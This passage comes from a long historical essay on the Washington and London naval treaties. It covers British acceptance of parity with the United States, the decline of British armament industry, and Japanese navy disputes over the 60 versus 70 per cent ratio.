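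Costlow quotes a study's conclusion that the hope of further agreements made it "inexpedient for the Admiralty to ask for more carriers or aircraft". By tonnage, this restraint deprived Britain of about one large carrier, or more if it would otherwise have replaced its older ones too. Britain began building the *Ark Royal* in 1935.

According to Hall, Japan was the only power at or near its limits in cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930, and it stayed there. While the London Treaty was in force, it had more cruisers than the United States and more submarines than either Britain or the United States. Some of its heavy cruisers reportedly weighed about 3,000 tons more than the 10,000 that Japan declared. Its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, immediately after the limits ended.

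The critics are therefore right that Japan did not copy American restraint. But Japan had promised only to stay within the limits, and except for the overweight ships, building up to them was allowed. The United States chose to build fewer ships than the limits allowed and got nothing in return because it had not asked for anything.

### The Ten Year Rule and American budgets

In August 1919 the British Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Christopher Miller's *Planning and Profits* (2018), a history of British naval arms manufacture, recounts that governments kept renewing the rule until 1932, when they revoked it after events in the Far East. Each renewal restarted the ten years, so a planner who followed the rule in 1931 would have prepared for no great war before 1941.

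The Cabinet adopted the rule two and a half years before the Washington Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The treaty may have made the rule easier to renew, since the assumption of a long peace was more believable while Japan was cooperating with Britain and the United States.

Governments also had a respectable military argument for waiting. Hall explains that they thought it prudent to leave some of their permitted tonnage unbuilt, because a ship built when danger appeared would be newer and better than one worn by years of peacetime service. A cruiser finished in 1925 would have been sixteen years old in 1941. But this argument did not account for how long ships took to build, how quickly politics could change, or the need to keep shipyards working in the meantime.

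In the United States, President Hoover was the decisive obstacle to naval building between 1930 and 1933. The General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, believed each country had to reach its London quota to maintain the balance. Andrade shows that Hoover saw the treaty as a step towards complete disarmament and did not want American building to revive tensions that the treaty had reduced.

After meeting Hoover on 12 September 1931, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that there was no need to build to treaty strength. "No wars are on now and no wars are in sight," he said. The Japanese army attacked in Manchuria six days later.

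Andrade concludes that naval planners adapted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. The main reply to the critics is that a limit does not constrain a fleet well below it.

### Whether the treaties discouraged permitted building

The reply is strong but incomplete, because a treaty can discourage building that it allows. Hoover's reasons for refusing ships came partly from the London Treaty. The Senate had a chance to prevent this in 1930, when David Walsh of Massachusetts proposed a formal statement that the United States intended to build, by 1936, all the tonnage the treaty allowed. Walsh feared that Congress would approve the quotas and then refuse to fund them, as it had refused the navy's requests in the 1920s. The Senate had already overwhelmingly rejected the same proposal as a resolution, and it approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9.

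Hall found the same effect in Britain. Ministers saw little point in building up to limits that the next conference might lower, and the Treasury encouraged the hope of lower limits because it was a useful argument against new ships. Britain also cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929, partly to encourage other countries to make cuts at the conferences.

American cruiser building provides a rough natural experiment on the effect of naval limits. The Geneva conference of 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen cruisers. Buckley describes this programme as an angry response to the failure more than a real wish to build, and says that President Coolidge had asked for the power to suspend it if another conference met. After the London conference succeeded in 1930, Congress declined to authorise the ships that the new treaty allowed. Congress therefore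 authorised more cruisers after the failed conference than after the successful one, as the critics would expect. But the Great Depression began between the two decisions, and would have made Congress less willing to fund ships whatever happened in London.

Hall judges that in 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race that would have taken both fleets well above the later London limits. Agreement removed their reason to race, and both navies stayed about the same size. If he is right, the London Treaty did reduce the number of cruisers available in 1941, even though neither navy came close to its quota for several years. Cruisers built for a race between Britain and the United States could still have been used against Japan.

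The size of this effect is hard to establish. Andrade points out that the London quotas allowed the United States to expand its navy considerably but did not allow Britain or Japan to do the same. A president who wanted a larger navy could have presented the treaty as a reason to build, and Hoover's successor, Franklin Roosevelt, did so.

### British armour, guns and shipyards

British industry had more capacity in 1918 than a peacetime navy could use. In *Warship Building on the Clyde*, Peebles (1986) found that by 1914 all the warship builders he studied had enlarged their yards and added expensive facilities, largely to meet demand for warships. Some of these builders would have had to shrink after the war even without a treaty.

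The building holiday made the contraction worse for shipyards and for the factories that made armour plate and heavy guns. Shipyards could look for merchant work, and Hall records that Cammell Laird and Thornycroft came to depend on it almost entirely, while other yards closed. Hall describes the armour and gun factories as the hardest hit. They had no comparable civilian market, and after the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, Britain started no battleship until 1937. By the end of the 1920s the Vickers-Armstrong combine was the only supplier of armour and heavy guns, and it worked with the Admiralty to keep plant and skilled workers together on very few orders.

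By 1937, according to *Planning and Profits*, Britain could not rearm as quickly as the government wanted because it lacked skilled workers and plant, and large guns and armour were severe bottlenecks. The treaties had largely removed the market for both, so their terms deserve much of the blame for the lost capacity to make them. The wider decline of the shipyards also had other causes, including weak demand for merchant ships and the Treasury's opposition to naval orders. *Planning and Profits* stresses the Treasury's role before 1931, when the Admiralty struggled to explain why it needed more or newer ships.

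Historians disagree about how far the decline went. Packard's *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* (2009) challenges the assumption of general decline and describes an industry with strengths as well as weaknesses. Maiolo's *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (2014) calls the navy's decline a "persistent myth" and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back rival navies. Miller, by contrast, considers the loss of private manufacturing capacity unquestionable. Maiolo and Miller may both be right, because a navy could keep its lead over rivals for some years while the factories supplying it shrank.

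The recovery also began before the limits expired. Gordon (1988), in *British Seapower and Procurement between the Wars*, places the turning point in 1932-34 and the move from re-equipment to rearmament in 1934-36. Britain was restoring its capacity while the treaties still prevented it from ordering battleships, the only orders that would have brought the armour and heavy gun works back to full use.

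American yards suffered less. Hall notes that they received more naval orders in the 1920s and had a protected merchant fleet to build for, and that American rearmament began in 1933, two years before Britain's. The United States still lost something by closing yards and dismissing skilled workers after 1922, then reopening the yards and training new workers in the 1930s, but Buckley observed that no historian had worked out how much.

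### The American naval acts

Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in March 1933, set aside $238 million of public works money for warships that June. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised enough ships to bring the navy up to the treaty limits and to replace ships that were too old. Congress still had to fund the ships year by year, but the act settled the question that Walsh had raised in 1930.

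The speed of this change supports the view that budgets, not the treaty text, had kept the American navy small. Hoover and Roosevelt were subject to the same quotas, but Hoover treated them as a maximum to stay below and Roosevelt treated them as a target. Costlow's statement that Congress was reluctant to fund warships throughout the 1920s and 1930s is too broad, since it fits the years up to 1933 much better than the later ones.

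The treaty limits continued to shape American plans after Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Congress did not authorise a fleet larger than the treaties had allowed until May 1938, when it added about 20 per cent. In July 1940, after the fall of France, the Two-Ocean Navy Act authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, about two and a half times the capital-ship tonnage that the Washington Treaty had allowed the United States.

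The act of 1940 came too late to affect the fleet of December 1941. The *North Carolina* took about three and a half years to build, so a battleship ordered in July 1940 could not be ready before 1943 without much faster work. Until then, the act mattered mainly because it showed Japanese planners that their position would soon worsen. A battleship had to be started by about mid-1938 to be in service by December 1941, and the United States had begun only two by then.

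### Jordan's defence and Maurer's criticism

Michael Ellis reaches a more favourable verdict in his review of John Jordan's *Warships After Washington*, a study of the five main fleets from 1922 to 1930. The review, *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (Libertarian Institute, 2025), concludes that the Washington Treaty achieved its limited aims and served the goals of all its signatories fairly well. Ellis admits that Jordan makes this case very quietly, so the firm wording is partly Ellis's. He argues that people judge the treaty a failure because it did not prevent the Second World War, which is a lot to expect of an agreement about the size of ships.

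The building records support Ellis on several points. No power built more capital ships than its allotment while the treaty lasted. Several navies exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, but in his view none gained a class of ship that upset the balance. He adds that Japanese designers miscalculated displacement, so Japan cheated by more than it intended. His defence is strongest for the 1920s, when no war with Japan was near and a smaller fleet carried little risk.

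The case for the treaties is weaker for the 1930s. Maurer, quoted by Costlow, argues that in that decade Britain and the United States committed "a serious strategic blunder" by trying to preserve the treaty system after international politics had changed, when they should have responded to its collapse by rearming faster. He writes that their slow start tempted Japanese naval leaders with the possibility of building a fleet to rival theirs. This criticism is compatible with Jordan's defence, since a treaty can work well for ten years and still be a mistake to prolong.

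The record of these years mostly supports Maurer. Hall reports that in preparing for the London conference of 1935, only the United States seriously considered further cuts in total tonnage, with Roosevelt proposing 20 per cent. Japan had been fighting in China since 1931. Britain designed the *King George V* class around 14-inch guns, which it wanted the treaty of 1936 to make the new maximum. Because Japan did not sign, the other powers could return to 16-inch guns, and the Americans fitted them to the *North Carolina*. Britain kept the smaller guns because a redesign would have delayed the ships. Meanwhile, according to The National Interest, Japan was building the *Yamato* class in great secrecy to keep Britain and the United States from learning how powerful its guns and armour were.

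Hall gives two reasons to qualify this criticism. The 1936 treaty did not limit the total size of each fleet, so from 1937 Britain and the United States could build as many ships as they could pay for. He also doubts that Britain's greatest need was for more battleships. Britain and Germany had agreed in 1935 on a maximum size for the German fleet, and Hall suggests that knowing this limit kept Britain from spending money on battleships when it needed that money for aircraft. More battleships would have added little to Britain's defence in 1940, while a shortage of aircraft could have been disastrous.

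## British cabinet papers and the acceptance of American parity

In 1921, British ministers agreed that the American navy could equal their own, and the ceilings on British capital ships came from that decision. Historians who have read the same Cabinet, Admiralty and Foreign Office papers disagree over whether Britain gave up its naval supremacy needlessly or could no longer afford it.

Britain had been lowering its naval aims since before the First World War. It tried to match the next two largest navies combined until 1909, when, Hall reports, the Admiralty realised that it could not afford to match Germany and the United States together. In 1920 Walter Long, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons that the navy should not be inferior to that of any other power. Brian McKercher, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's volume, quotes the Admiralty privately conceding that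 year that a fleet as large as any other single power's was the most it could hope for in the near future. Equality with the United States was therefore Britain's official minimum before the Washington Conference met, and the treaty also made it the maximum for capital ships and aircraft carriers.

### Restraint, rearmament and the German precedent

At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, Prime Minister Lloyd George first tried to bargain, threatening to withhold British support for the League of Nations unless President Wilson accepted a naval agreement that kept Britain ahead. The two governments could not agree on the relative size of their fleets, and the attempt failed.

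Britain then tried setting an example. It had cancelled three ships of the *Hood* class at the end of the war and started no others. Lord Grey, ambassador in Washington in the second half of 1919, advised the government to keep its naval estimates moderate, expecting that the Americans would do the same. The Americans continued work on their 1916 programme, however, and by the end of 1920 Britain risked falling behind both the United States and Japan in modern ships.

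The Admiralty wanted to build new capital ships. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the battle of Jutland in 1916, recommended at least twelve to keep pace with the Americans. He also proposed a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships as a defence against Japan. That fleet would have cost £14 million a year to run, about a quarter of what Britain spent on its whole navy in 1923. Admiral Beatty, the First Sea Lord, said he would resign rather than surrender supremacy to America.

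The Admiralty's estimates suggested that even a large programme would not preserve that supremacy. According to Maurer, it projected that by 1928 Britain would have 13 capital ships designed since Jutland, which fits the existing *Hood* plus a dozen new ones, while the United States would have 24 modern ships. But Buckley's estimate for the same year, which measured all capital-ship tonnage rather than only modern ships, put Britain slightly ahead. The Admiralty was asking for new ships, and counting modern ones made the need look greater.

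On 14 December 1920, Lloyd George told the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, that a decision to build against the United States would be the biggest since 1914 and would bring "precisely the same tension" as the naval competition with Germany. Wilson's adviser Edward House had already made the same comparison to Lloyd George in Paris. In January 1921, Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office wrote to House that American arguments for a big navy resembled those of "the Tirpitz crowd", the supporters of the admiral who had built up the German fleet.

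Ministers drew opposite conclusions from this history. Lloyd George took it as a reason to avoid a race. Winston Churchill had argued in August 1919 that Britain could stop building major warships altogether, but in February 1921 he wanted about four capital ships a year for four or five years, modelled on the programme he had announced against Germany in 1912. The following month the Cabinet reluctantly agreed to fund four battle cruisers.

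Lloyd George's position is hard to establish from official minutes alone. The newspaper owner Lord Riddell recorded in his diary that the Prime Minister "would pawn his shirt" rather than let America dominate the seas. That was an outburst among friends, whereas the minutes record a cautious argument to colleagues who had to find the money. The decision to fund the battle cruisers is better evidence than either source that Britain was prepared to compete if it could not get an agreement.

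The war debt was another reason for Britain to seek a naval agreement. Sir Auckland Geddes, the British ambassador in Washington, warned in January 1921 that the incoming Harding administration intended to prevent Britain from repaying in goods and to treat it as "a vassal State" until it had paid. Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, told Churchill that if Britain refused to stop building ships and end its association with Japan, the Americans could ask for their interest and arrears. In October the Cabinet noted that the financial position had "an important bearing" on the Washington Conference, although the debt was not on the agenda. These documents are good evidence of British fears, but they do not establish that the American government planned to use the debt in this way.

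### The end of the alliance with Japan

Britain made its alliance with Japan in 1902 and renewed it in 1905 and 1911. The alliance allowed Britain to keep its main fleet in European waters, and in the First World War Japan drove the Germans from the Pacific and protected British supplies there. The alliance was due to expire in 1921, just as Britain was deciding how to respond to the American programme.

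The case for renewing the Anglo-Japanese alliance was mainly military. In June 1921 Arthur Balfour, who had helped to conclude the original alliance, presented the Committee of Imperial Defence's view to the Imperial Conference, a meeting of the British and Dominion prime ministers. He warned that ending the alliance could turn "a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" when Britain was not ready to fight one. Renewal would also postpone the cost of enlarging Asian bases and storing oil there. Curzon believed that the alliance gave Britain some control over Japan's ambitions. Australia and New Zealand wanted to stay on good terms with Japan. Canada put relations with the United States first, and Jan Smuts of South Africa argued that safety depended on working with the Americans.

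The Foreign Office was torn over the alliance with Japan. In February 1921 it wrote that Japan aspired to "the hegemony of the Far East", and that Britain would not obviously need the alliance if it could count on American cooperation. Since Britain could not, the Foreign Office advised keeping the alliance until Britain, Japan and the United States had reached an understanding.

American opposition made it risky for Britain to renew its alliance with Japan. Hughes told the British informally that renewal in any form worried him. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that the U.S. Navy's General Board was "reasonably certain" Japan would join Britain in a war against the United States. If the alliance continued, the board wanted a navy equal to the British and Japanese navies combined. Renewing the alliance as a counterweight to American sea power might therefore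 have led the United States to build more ships.

On the eve of the conference, Balfour offered Hughes a draft agreement between Britain, Japan and the United States. According to a 1922 American naval article reproduced by Teaching American History, Britain had hoped to expand its alliance with Japan to include the Americans. The Foreign Office acknowledged in a memorandum that without the old military clauses the new agreement would be "merely a declaration of policy". With France added, it became the Four-Power Treaty, which replaced Britain's alliance with Japan with a promise to confer.

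### A delegation without instructions

British ministers accepted parity at a conference they had barely prepared for. In July 1921 they had said their main aim was to persuade the United States to give up its plan for a great navy, but they did not expect to succeed. Lloyd George thought the conference would open with a blare of trumpets and soon become dull, and he declined to lead the delegation. Curzon suggested including a member of the opposition because the conference was likely to fail.

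Balfour went instead, sailing in November without a negotiating brief. On arrival he cabled home that he understood his task as obtaining the largest limitation of armaments consistent with the safety of the Empire. Historians therefore have no document in which the Cabinet weighed parity in advance and instructed him to accept it.

A month earlier, the Naval Staff had accepted equality with the United States in the Atlantic, asked for a 3:2 margin over Japan, and opposed a building holiday. Hughes's plan offered that equality and a 5:3 margin over Japan, slightly better than the staff had requested. The main conflict was over the building holiday, which Beatty hurried home to oppose, but the government intended to accept the plan whether or not the Admiralty agreed. The National Interest quotes Churchill telling the American ambassador that his hat was "as high as he could throw it".

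Goldstein sees fear of France as a further motive in the records. The Committee of Imperial Defence estimated that France could mobilise 100 divisions and its eastern European allies another 79. On 22 November the Cabinet worried that Britain might leave Washington as the only disarmed power in Europe. Goldstein concludes that ministers saw the main threat to Britain in Europe and treated friendship with the United States as insurance against it. The papers clearly show the anxiety about France, but the idea that ministers deliberately sought insurance is harder to reconcile with the fact that the delegation had to write its own instructions.

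### Barnett's "catastrophe" and Maurer's "cold war"

The harshest verdict on the conference comes from the British historian Correlli Barnett, who called it "one of the major catastrophes of English history" in *The Collapse of British Power* (1972). Maurer summarises Barnett as arguing that Britain should have let the conference fail, renewed the Japanese alliance and built more ships. Global Maritime History adds that Barnett blamed "romantic internationalists" for sacrificing naval superiority against the advice of senior officers. He also adopted the Admiralty's point that losing the alliance left Britain needing a larger navy just as the treaty reduced its fleet.

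Japan, which Balfour had described as a faithful friend, did become a formidable enemy, and this is the best evidence for Barnett's view. Goldstein replies that war with Japan could have come whatever happened at Washington. Japan's interests had already diverged from Britain's. In 1915 it had presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which Hall describes as amounting to a claim to hegemony over much of the country, and Japanese trade threatened to displace British trade there. An alliance might have restrained Japan, or it might have forced Britain to choose later between supporting Japanese expansion and breaking with its ally.

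Barnett's alternative also depended on Parliament paying for a dozen capital ships during a severe slump, and on the United States not building more in response. We cannot know from cabinet papers whether either would have happened. The papers show that ministers took this course seriously enough to begin funding it, which weakens the charge that they were naive.

Maurer reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the conference prevented "an incipient cold war" between Britain and the United States. If it had failed, he estimates, another year of work would have left five American battleships and two battle cruisers more than half built, and governments would have found it harder to scrap them. This assumes that Congress would have kept funding the ships. Maurer also thinks that war between the two countries was unlikely because both had open political systems. He therefore credits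 the treaty with sparing them years of expense and hostility, which is more plausible than crediting it with preventing a war.

### How much supremacy Britain lost

Barnett assumed that Britain lost its naval supremacy in 1922. Other historians doubt this, and the answer depends on whether they judge supremacy by industry and trade, ships in service, or what each navy had to do.

| Measure | Britain | United States |
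|---|---|---|
| Steel output, 1913 (United States = 100) | about 25 | 100 |
| Share of world exports, 1913 | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Share of world exports, 1929 | 11.8% | 16% |
| Modern capital ships expected by 1928 without a treaty | 13 | 24 |
| Capital-ship tonnage kept under the treaty | 558,950 | 525,850 |

McKercher and John Ferris have stressed how strong Britain remained in the 1920s, Ferris in a 1991 article titled "The Greatest Power on Earth". In a later essay, which Global Maritime History summarises, Ferris argued that foreign shipbuilding would have reduced Britain's naval lead as quickly as the treaty did. On this view, Britain gave up at Washington only what it was about to lose, and other navies stopped building in return.

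Lisio goes further in *British Naval Supremacy and Anglo-American Antagonisms, 1914-1930*, arguing that the United States offered equality when it was on its way to supremacy, and that Britain used the naval conferences to keep its own dominance. British cruiser policy gives his argument some support. Parity did not yet apply to cruisers, and in December 1921 the Admiralty was aiming for more than twice as many as the United States.

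Hall, by contrast, concludes that the treaties allowed Britain to cede supremacy gracefully "under the guise of conceding 'parity'". He argues that equal numbers gave the Americans the stronger position because the two navies had different jobs. Britain kept ships in the West Indies, the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the Persian Gulf and the South Pacific, and had to consider threats from several European navies as well as Japan. The United States could concentrate on Japan and move its fleet between oceans through the Panama Canal.

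These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ferris and Lisio mainly describe the 1920s, when the United States left much of its permitted fleet unbuilt, while Hall follows the system to its end in 1936. Britain kept a lead in ships for most of the first decade but accepted the American right to an equal fleet.

### The cruiser quarrel of 1927

Relations between Britain and the United States reached their low point in 1927, according to Hall, which suggests that the Washington Treaty of 1922 had not ended their rivalry. President Coolidge had called a conference at Geneva to extend the treaty's limits to smaller warships. The British, American and Japanese delegates agreed on destroyers and submarines, but Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, totaling about 500,000 tons, while the Americans wanted 50, totaling about 400,000 tons. Both governments accepted equality in principle but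 disagreed over the level at which to set it.

The dispute was partly about blockade. Between 1914 and 1917 British cruisers had stopped American trade with Germany, and the United States wanted enough cruisers to protect its trade if it stayed neutral in another war. Britain wanted to keep the option of blockade and to protect its own imports. The Washington Treaty had dealt with neither problem.

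Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Cabinet in July 1927 that it was right to go on calling war with the United States "unthinkable", but that "everyone knows that this is not true". McKercher reads this partly as a bid for standing in the Conservative Party, and within months Churchill was cutting the cruiser programme to save money. A Cabinet paper can serve a minister's career as well as state his beliefs. Even so, a senior minister thought this argument would persuade his colleagues five years after the treaty. Lord Cecil, one of the two British delegates, resigned from the government over the failure, and Americans took his resignation as proof that they had been right.

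The Foreign Office pressed for a settlement because Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, and his advisers believed that only the United States could outbuild Britain and that a quarrel might provoke it to do so. By March 1929 Chamberlain had persuaded the Cabinet to explore an agreement on blockade. The Conservatives lost the election in May, and Ramsay MacDonald, the new Labour Prime Minister, visited President Hoover in October with two officials who had advised Chamberlain. The two leaders decided to leave blockade aside and settle the numbers.

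The London Treaty of 1930 extended parity to the remaining types of warship and allowed Britain 50 cruisers, 20 fewer than it had demanded at Geneva. The treaty allowed the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain about 50,000 tons more in light ones. McKercher attributes the lower British total largely to domestic politics. MacDonald had attacked the Conservatives over Geneva for two years and needed an agreement, and his supporters expected cuts.

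Tension eased after 1930, even though the argument over blockade remained unsettled. This suggests that the contest over numbers had become a grievance in itself, which a treaty could remove. New leaders also helped, and both governments wanted to save money as the Depression took hold. Hall finds that the remaining hostility faded by 1936 as Japan and Germany became more threatening. The Washington Treaty had a narrower effect, confining the rivalry of the 1920s to cruisers. Maurer considers a cruiser race much cheaper and less provocative than a race in battleships.

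### Why Britain gave way peacefully

Political scientists call the replacement of one leading power by another a power transition, and many expect it to lead to war. Kori Schake, an American scholar of security policy, told Stanford News (2017) that the transition from British to American leadership was the only peaceful one in history. Her book *Safe Passage* follows it from the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 to the Second World War. In an excerpt, *A Tale of Two Hegemons* (Schake, 2017), she calls the Washington agreement "a triumph for America" and notes that support for the 1916 programme was already flagging.

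Schake's main explanation is that Britain and the United States came to see themselves in each other, as the review in Providence (2019) puts it. She doubts that China could succeed the United States in the same way. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Safe Passage*, she argues that China would need force because it lacks an ideology that could attract Americans as American ideology attracted the British.

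The British papers support her only in part. In 1921 the Foreign Office called the United States a friend "united to us by race, tradition, community of interests and ideals". Yet Chamberlain had told the Cabinet a few months earlier that the Americans might as well be living in a different world, and other officials found them erratic and ignorant. Some of the sense of kinship was racial rather than democratic. In a Foreign Office briefing for the Washington delegation, Victor Wellesley recommended closer cooperation with the United States to restore "white solidarity".

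American capacity explains more of the timing of Britain's acceptance of parity. Ministers repeatedly worried that the United States could outspend them, and Hall regards parity as recognition of a change that industry and finance had already made inevitable. But Britain had not given way to a stronger industrial power before. Germany's industrial production had passed Britain's by the early 1890s, and Britain responded to the German fleet by outbuilding it.

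Geography and territory help explain the difference. Germany's fleet lay across the North Sea from Britain, while America's main bases were an ocean away. Britain had also settled its most dangerous territorial disputes with the United States a generation earlier. Hall describes a policy of "outright appeasement" after the Venezuelan crisis of 1895-96, when Britain could not spare ships from Europe to confront a navy with only three modern battleships. Long before there was a naval treaty, Britain deferred to American wishes over the Alaskan boundary and the planned canal through Central America. Canada's long, indefensible border remained a reason to avoid a quarrel, but by 1921 neither country claimed land the other held.

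The treaty made the last stage of Britain's acceptance of parity cheaper and less humiliating. The government could tell the British public that it had accepted an equal, and the United States gave up ships in return. Those advantages depended on the two governments having little else to fight over. Japan also signed, but Britain and the United States opposed its ambitions in China, and many Japanese naval officers regarded their country's place in the ratio as an insult.

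## Japanese navy records on the unequal ratio, security and prestige

From 1907 the Japanese navy held that it needed a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as America's. At Washington, Japan accepted 60 per cent in capital ships. Some officers thought this shortfall would lose Japan a war, and a better ratio might have reassured them. Others objected that a sovereign country should not have to accept a smaller navy than anyone else's, and only equality would have satisfied them. Many officers made both complaints, so their motives are hard to separate.

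Sadao Asada's chapter *From Washington to London*, in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, draws on the papers of Enomoto Juji, who advised the navy on international law at all the interwar naval conferences. Earlier histories of the London conference relied mainly on the records of the Navy Ministry, which ran the navy's administration and dealt with the Cabinet. Asada gave more space to the Naval General Staff, which planned operations and included most of the treaties' opponents. Staff officers wrote some of these papers to stiffen ministers' resolve before a negotiation, so an officer who called 70 per cent an absolute minimum did not necessarily believe it.

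### The arithmetic of 10:7

The doctrine started from an estimate that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. At a ratio of 10:7 the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than the Japanese, slightly too weak to be sure of winning. At 10:6 it would be 67 per cent stronger, well above the threshold. The threshold corresponds to a ratio of 10:6.67, so Japan would have a small margin of safety at 70 per cent but not at 60 per cent.

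American officers made a similar calculation. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes their rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, through wear, fouled hulls, low morale and attacks on the way. A fleet fighting in the western Pacific would lose about 30 per cent. Ten American ships would then be only as effective as seven, so a 10:7 ratio made the fleets equal and a 10:6 ratio gave the Americans a 17 per cent advantage, which the officers considered barely adequate.

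A fleet's advantage in battle can be larger than its advantage in numbers. If every ship can fire at any enemy ship, the larger fleet fires more shells and has more ships to share the damage. Under Lanchester's square law, a formula from 1914, the fighting strength of a fleet of similar ships therefore rises with the square of the number of ships. The table applies the law to the ratios the two navies argued over.

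| American to Japanese ships | American lead on paper | Lead after a 30% loss on the voyage | Squared strengths on paper | Squared strengths after the voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:7 | 43% | none | 2.0 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 10:6.67 | 50% | 5% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10:6 | 67% | 17% | 2.8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Under the square law, if seven effective American ships fought seven Japanese ships to the finish, both sides would lose every ship. Against six, the Americans would win with the equivalent of between three and four ships left. A ten-point difference in the ratio could therefore decide a battle, if battles followed this formula. *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, by MacKay, Price and Wood, applies the law to the battle of Jutland but combines it with the position of the fleets and the commanders' decisions, which a treaty ratio cannot measure.

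Japanese planners had some evidence for the 50 per cent threshold. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a confidential plan by three American officers for an offensive across the Pacific. The Naval General Staff concluded from this and similar reports that the Americans wanted a superiority of at least three to two. Asada could not identify that plan in the American archives, though he found a very similar document from the same year. Admiral Kato Kanji, a leading opponent of the Washington Treaty, remarked that the two navies' studies "tallied exactly", which was why the Americans demanded a 60 per cent ratio for Japan and the Japanese demanded 70. Both navies learned their strategy from the American writer Alfred Mahan. A ratio that kept Japan's home waters safe also prevented the United States from defending the Philippines, so no single figure could satisfy both navies.

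Calculations of the ratio Japan needed also varied. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, the American admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese officers that a ratio of 50 per cent would practically give them equality in their own waters, and that 60 per cent was already generous. His figure implies that the American fleet would lose half its strength on the voyage there, far more than the 30 per cent in the usual rule.

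The 70 per cent doctrine did not begin as a response to an American threat. U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* names Sato Tetsutaro as one of three instructors who shaped Japanese naval thought between 1900 and 1912. Sato and his colleagues defined the navy's "hypothetical enemy" as whichever power could bring the greatest force against Japan, friendly or not. Asada calls the United States of 1907 a "budgetary enemy", a convenient standard for requesting money. By 1918, after quarrels over China, Siberia and Japanese immigrants in California, more officers expected an actual war. They kept the 70 per cent figure, and war games and manoeuvres turned it into an unquestioned belief.

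### The two Katos at Washington

Kato Tomosaburo, the Navy Minister who led Japan's delegation, had designed the eight-eight programme and was among the first to see that Japan could not complete it. In February 1919 he told a budget committee of the Diet that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". The First World War had convinced him that warships were of little use without the industry and trade to support them. In December 1921 he said that only the United States could lend Japan money, according to Oh (2025), in *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*.

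Hughes's opening speech dumbfounded Kato, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. He defined national defence as avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy. He also thought that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few points in the ratio, and he accepted 60 per cent in return for the non-fortification clause. He cabled home that reports of Britain and the United States bullying Japan were "a fantasy".

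Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to Kato Tomosaburo, drew the opposite lesson from the First World War. The United States could quickly turn its factories to building warships, so it could safely keep a modest navy in peacetime. Japan could not build so quickly, so it needed more ships ready on the first day and an early victory before American industry could decide the war. This argument about safety is coherent, but without a treaty Japan would have faced the same American industry with no limit on the warships it could build.

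His other argument was that Japan, as a sovereign nation, had a right to equality, 10:10, so asking for only 70 per cent was already its greatest possible concession. He called 60 per cent an "unbearable humiliation" and compared the agreement to an "unequal treaty", the name for the one-sided agreements Western powers had imposed in Asia in the nineteenth century. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, someone saw him in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

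Kato Tomosaburo won by authority more than persuasion. He ignored a navy committee that had resolved in the summer of 1921 that Japan absolutely required 70 per cent. Kato Kanji went behind his back and ordered a telegraph officer to send objections to Tokyo, but Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Togo, the navy's greatest hero. Asada thinks this success caused trouble later, because Japanese institutions normally worked by consensus and the losing side never accepted the decision. Kato Tomosaburo became Prime Minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. Asada considers him the navy's last effective leader, according to the Japan Society's review of his later book, *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*.

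### Complaints about safety, rank and careers, 1922-30

The treaty also damaged careers. The Naval Academy's entering class in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before, and the dismissal of serving officers caused more anger than the scrapping of ships. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination of a prime minister in May 1932 came from classes affected by these cuts. A better ratio might have saved some posts, but an officer who lost his career to the treaty had reason to hate it whether or not he cared about national prestige or strategy.

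In February 1923 the government approved a new defence policy, which the army and navy staffs had agreed on before consulting the dying Kato Tomosaburo. The policy named the United States as the main enemy of both services and predicted a clash "sooner or later" over China and racial prejudice against Japanese immigrants. A navy committee on arms limitation recommended that Japan open with a claim to equality at the next conference and settle for 80 per cent, but senior officers rejected this and kept to 70. At this stage equality was a bargaining position for most of the navy, even if Kato Kanji believed in it.

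The fleet trained as though the shortfall was a real danger. Kato Kanji, its commander from December 1926, ordered night exercises so risky that four ships collided in August 1927, with 120 casualties. Afterwards he told his officers that they needed more of these drills, to which the navy had devoted itself since accepting the ratio. His willingness to accept such risks in training is evidence that he feared defeat, but he also used the speech to keep resentment of the treaty alive.

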